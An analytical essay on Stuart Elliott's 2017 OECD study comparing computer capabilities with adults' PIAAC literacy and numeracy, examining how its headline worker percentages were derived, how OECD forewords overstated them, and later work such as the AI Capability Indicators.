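To produce the 2017 report's headline figures about workers, Elliott combined the panel's ratings of test questions with each adult's PIAAC score and answers about using the skills at work. He reported that 62% of workers in OECD countries use the PIAAC skills every day at a proficiency that computers were close to reproducing. Another 13% use them every day at a higher proficiency, and the remaining 25% do not use them daily.

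### Where the cut-off lies

The split between the 62% and the 13% depends on the proficiency level Elliott assigned to computers, which he did not name in the report's summary. His main estimate was near Level 2 in all three skills, but a cut-off at Level 2 doesn't fit his percentages.

*Is Education Losing the Race with Technology?*, the OECD's 2023 report on the repeat of the study, gives similar figures for literacy and numeracy. They are averages over the 39 countries and economies in PIAAC, and some of the values below were calculated from the published ones by subtraction.

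| Share of all workers | Literacy | Numeracy |
|---|---|---|
| Use the skill daily | 70% | 50% |
| Use it daily, at Level 2 or below | 32% | 27% |
| Use it daily, at Level 3 | 27% | 17% |
| Use it daily, above Level 3 | 11% | 6% |

If computers were at Level 2, 38% of workers would use literacy daily at a higher proficiency than computers, about three times Elliott's 13%. If computers were at Level 3, 11% would use it daily at a higher proficiency and 59% at the same proficiency or lower, close to Elliott's 13% and 62%. The figures should not be expected to match exactly, because Elliott combined three skills and covered only OECD countries.

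The 62% almost certainly rests on Elliott's upper bound for computer performance, which drew partly on forecasts for 2026. Elliott came close to confirming this in an October 2017 article. He wrote that existing techniques were close to letting computers perform at Level 3 in literacy and numeracy, which was his upper bound and is at or above the proficiency of 89% of adults. Révai and colleagues also suggest this in the OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1* (2021), where they describe the result as comparing workers with the "projected" level of computer capabilities.

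How Elliott combined the skills is less clear. Nobody can score above Level 3 in problem solving, because it is the top band. He may have counted workers as above computers if they scored higher than computers in any one skill, which would also explain why his 13% is slightly larger than the literacy figure.

Using the main estimate as the cut-off would put about a third of workers, instead of about 60%, at or below the level of computers in literacy. The OECD's catalogue entry for Elliott's report describes the 13% as having a proficiency "clearly higher than computers", which is fair because they exceed even a generous estimate of what computers could do. The 62% is harder to defend as a statement about 2016, because it includes all the Level 3 workers, who on the main estimate still read better than computers did.

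Elliott had reason to look ahead because he was writing about the coming decades, and the later literacy ratings reached his cut-off. The 2021 panel placed computers above Level 3 in literacy, so the OECD could use a main estimate as the basis for its own figure, which was that AI might affect the literacy tasks of 59% of workers. The numeracy ratings fell between Levels 2 and 3, so the OECD gave two figures, 27% of workers for a cut-off at Level 2 and 44% for one at Level 3.

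### Proficient workers and easy tasks

Both reports classify workers by their test scores, not by how hard their work is. A lawyer who scores at Level 4 may spend the morning on routine emails. Elliott's method counts her among the 13%, although a computer that reads at Level 2 might handle much of that reading.

Easy reading is common at work. In its 2023 report, the OECD counts people as daily users of literacy if they do any of the listed reading activities every day. On average, 52% of workers read memos or mails daily and 37% read directions or instructions, but 8% read professional journals and 8% read books. In numeracy, between 26% and 38% do each of the simpler tasks daily, such as working out costs or using a calculator, while 3% use advanced mathematics or statistics. The OECD concluded that AI is more likely to affect workers with easier tasks, whatever their proficiency.

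The 13% is therefore better read as the share of workers who use these skills daily and could move to harder reading or calculation if computers took over the easier kind. It is not a count of safe jobs. This interpretation also fits Elliott's main concern, whether people displaced from some tasks would have the skills for those that remained.

### More reading at work, fewer strong readers

Elliott also studied how the use of literacy at work had changed since the 1990s. PIAAC had run only one cycle by then, so he compared its results with those of a similar test from that decade, the International Adult Literacy Survey. He found that workers at every level of proficiency had become more likely to use literacy at work, while the share of the workforce with high proficiency had fallen in most OECD countries. Most of the growth in reading at work therefore came from people with low or moderate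 proficiency.

This result conflicts with a common reading of the economic evidence. Many economists measure skill by wages, and they had concluded from the growth in well-paid jobs that more people now work with high skills. Elliott thought this was wrong, at least for literacy, because a job can pay more without its holder reading any better.

He expected computers to reverse the trend, because any extra reading employers had been giving to people at Levels 2 and 3 was the kind of work computers were closest to being able to do.

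But the fall in high proficiency was small. The OECD later described the change in adults' literacy as marginal on average across 19 countries and economies over periods of 13 to 18 years. The shift was larger in the United States than in other developed countries, according to Elliott's article in Issues in Science and Technology. The comparison is better evidence that decades of investment in education had failed to raise adult literacy than that literacy was collapsing.

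### Why more schooling might not be enough

Elliott doubted that more education, the standard advice to workers threatened by automation, would work for the PIAAC skills, because no country's education system brings the vast majority of adults above the level that computers were close to reproducing.

Figures in Elliott's October 2017 article show how far away that goal was. Across the OECD, 11% of adults were above Level 3. Among adults with tertiary education, the share was 21% in literacy and 23% in numeracy. The highest national shares for this group were 37% in literacy (Japan) and 36% in numeracy (Sweden). Even if all adults had a tertiary education and every country matched those results, most adults would still be at or below Level 3. The real outcome would probably be worse, because people who now complete tertiary education tend to have been better readers to begin with.

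In Issues in Science and Technology, Elliott accepted that education improves literacy and that some countries do this much better than others. His argument was about how much and how quickly education could raise literacy. People often propose future jobs that involve critical thinking or creativity, but he found it hard to imagine anyone doing such work well without enough literacy to answer Level 4 questions like the one about the book search.

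Elliott's argument depends on two premises. The first, that no country brings most adults above Level 3, is well documented. The second, that computers would soon be at Level 3, rested in 2017 on the upper bound. If computers were only at Level 2, about 45% of adults would already have been ahead of them in literacy, and raising that share above half would have looked like an ordinary aim for education policy. The 2021 ratings strengthened the argument as it applies to literacy.

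The OECD considered teaching people the parts of literacy that are hardest for computers. The next table compares the 2021 panel's majority ratings with the average adult's chance of answering each kind of question correctly.

| What the question requires | Computers, 2021 | Average adult |
|---|---|---|
| Locating information | 94% | 57% |
| Interpreting and connecting it | 71% | 43% |
| Evaluating and reflecting on it | 44% | 37% |

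The panel put computers ahead of the average adult even on evaluation, but their lead was smallest there, and the OECD recommended strengthening that skill, partly because it also helps people recognize misinformation. The OECD added that if the forecasts for 2026 proved right, high proficiency might no longer be enough to compete with AI, and schools might do better to teach students to work with it.

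### How the claim grew in the retelling

The forewords to two OECD volumes replaced the careful phrase "close to reproducing" with stronger ones. Andreas Schleicher, the OECD's director for education and skills, signed both forewords.

In the foreword to Elliott's report, Schleicher wrote that two-thirds of workers use the skills at a level "on a par with that of computers". This implies that computers had reached Level 3, although even the upper bound only came close to it. He also rounded 62% up to two-thirds, although it is closer to three-fifths. He did add that computers would not immediately take on every task they could do.

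In the foreword to the OECD's 2021 volume, Schleicher wrote that the pilot had shown that AI "outperformed the majority of humans" on basic information-processing tasks "already in 2017". The experts made their ratings in 2016, as the volume's first chapter states. More importantly, no AI system had attempted the tasks. Schleicher mentions in the preceding sentence that the comparison used expert judgement, but a reader who quotes only the conclusion will take it for a test result. It would be more accurate to say that most of the experts' evidence put computers level with or ahead of more than half of adults.

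### Adoption and employment

Elliott expected the techniques of 2016 to take several decades to have their full effect on the economy, because new production technologies spread slowly and some never come into wide use. The OECD later said that the pace depends partly on the cost of the technology, the capital available, regulation and whether people accept it.

Elliott argued in Issues in Science and Technology that even a delay of a decade or two might not give governments enough time to respond, because education is also slow to improve.

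Elliott also wrote that the study did not provide a complete basis for forecasting employment, and that the workers in the 62% would not necessarily lose their jobs. He nevertheless thought it reasonable to conclude that overall demand would fall for workers whose PIAAC skills were no better than computers', reducing employment in some cases and wages in others. This conclusion predicts the direction of the change, though not its size, and it goes further than his own caveats allow. Ratings of test questions can show which tasks computers might do, but not how much more of a product people will buy when it gets cheaper or what new work employers will create.

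Economists usually give those effects a large role. In their standard view, as the OECD summarized it in 2023, if AI does some tasks faster and more accurately, companies can produce at lower cost. This raises demand for their products, and so raises employment in those companies and their suppliers. AI also creates new work directly. US job openings that asked for AI-related skills rose from around 20,000 in 2012 to almost 150,000 in 2018, though that is a small number in a workforce of more than 150 million.

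Elliott replied in Issues in Science and Technology that an economy can organize itself around whatever work is left for people, provided they can do it. About 80% of the workforce was in agriculture two centuries ago, and only a few percent is today. Mechanization in the nineteenth century replaced craftwork with more standardized tasks, which were easy to train people for. A shift to harder tasks is more difficult, and he thought it might not be feasible for most of the workforce within a few decades. He therefore disagrees with the standard view mainly about whether workers can acquire the skills that new jobs will require, and much less about whether there will be new jobs.

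### Expert judgement in place of working systems

Elliott acknowledged in the same article that the analysis relied on experts' opinions instead of the performance of working systems. There was little alternative in 2016, before large language models could attempt a question without a year of preparation.

In 2023 the OECD reported how OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had done on tasks from the Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA), its test of 15-year-olds in reading, mathematics and science. Both models did better than the average student in reading and science. In mathematics, GPT-3.5 answered 35% of the tasks in November 2022 and GPT-4 answered 40% in March 2023, while students answer 51% on average.

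PISA and PIAAC have different questions and different test-takers, so the mathematics scores cannot be compared with the 66% that the experts predicted for computers in PIAAC numeracy. The conditions also differed, since the experts allowed for a team that would adapt techniques to the test, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were general-purpose models. In both exercises, computers did better with text than with mathematics.

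Much stronger models have since replaced both systems, so a score of 40% is not evidence of whether computers in 2026 can answer all the PIAAC numeracy questions, as the 2021 panel forecast. The direct way to check that forecast, and the matching one for literacy, is to run a current model on the 56 numeracy questions and the 57 literacy questions.

Even a perfect score would not prove that a computer could use the tested skills at work. Developers can train a system to pass a particular test without making it able to do similar tasks, a problem known as overfitting. The OECD warned in 2023 that a computer with the same score as an adult might handle everyday reading and calculation less flexibly.

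### Skills outside the test

Literacy, numeracy and problem solving with computers are a small part of what people do at work. Elliott wrote that they are central to some tasks and peripheral to others, and that many tasks combine them with common sense, expert reasoning, vision, physical movement or social interaction.

In its 2023 report, the OECD looked at how many workers combine literacy or numeracy with eight other kinds of activity in PIAAC's questions about work, including writing, organizing, influencing people and physical work. It found that 36% of all workers use literacy daily together with at least five of these activities, and that less than 1% use literacy or numeracy daily with none. A computer that reads well can therefore take over part of many jobs but the whole of very few. The 20% of workers who combine daily literacy with no more than three of the other activities are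 probably more exposed.

The other skills won't necessarily protect people. In Issues in Science and Technology, Elliott used social skills as an example. Computers could by then recognize a face or answer a direct request for information, as most people can. They could not conduct a delicate negotiation or win back an angry customer's trust, but many people can't either. Elliott wanted to know how many people are better than computers at each skill, which nobody had measured for most skills.

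The OECD set up its Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills project in 2019 to fill this gap. According to the OECD's 2021 volume, the project began by asking psychologists and computer scientists which human skills it should cover and which tests might measure them. By 2023 the OECD had also collected expert ratings on PISA science questions and vocational training tests, and had begun to use benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks that researchers run on actual AI systems.

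The project led to the OECD's AI Capability Indicators of 2025, which rate AI on a five-level scale in each of nine domains, including language, vision and social interaction. Like the pilot, the indicators describe computers in terms of human abilities, using levels that a policy maker can understand. They cover far more of what people do at work than the pilot did. The ratings combine working systems' benchmark results with expert judgement, which is still needed where no good benchmark exists.

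The new scales also lack a count of the people above each level, which PIAAC provides.

In 2026 the OECD added a measure that maps the indicators to occupations. The pilot had no such step, because it drew conclusions about workers directly from their test scores and daily use of a skill. The new measure accounts for differences in the abilities that occupations need, but it brings back the difficulty of judging what each job requires, which Révai and colleagues had found in the older studies of automation.
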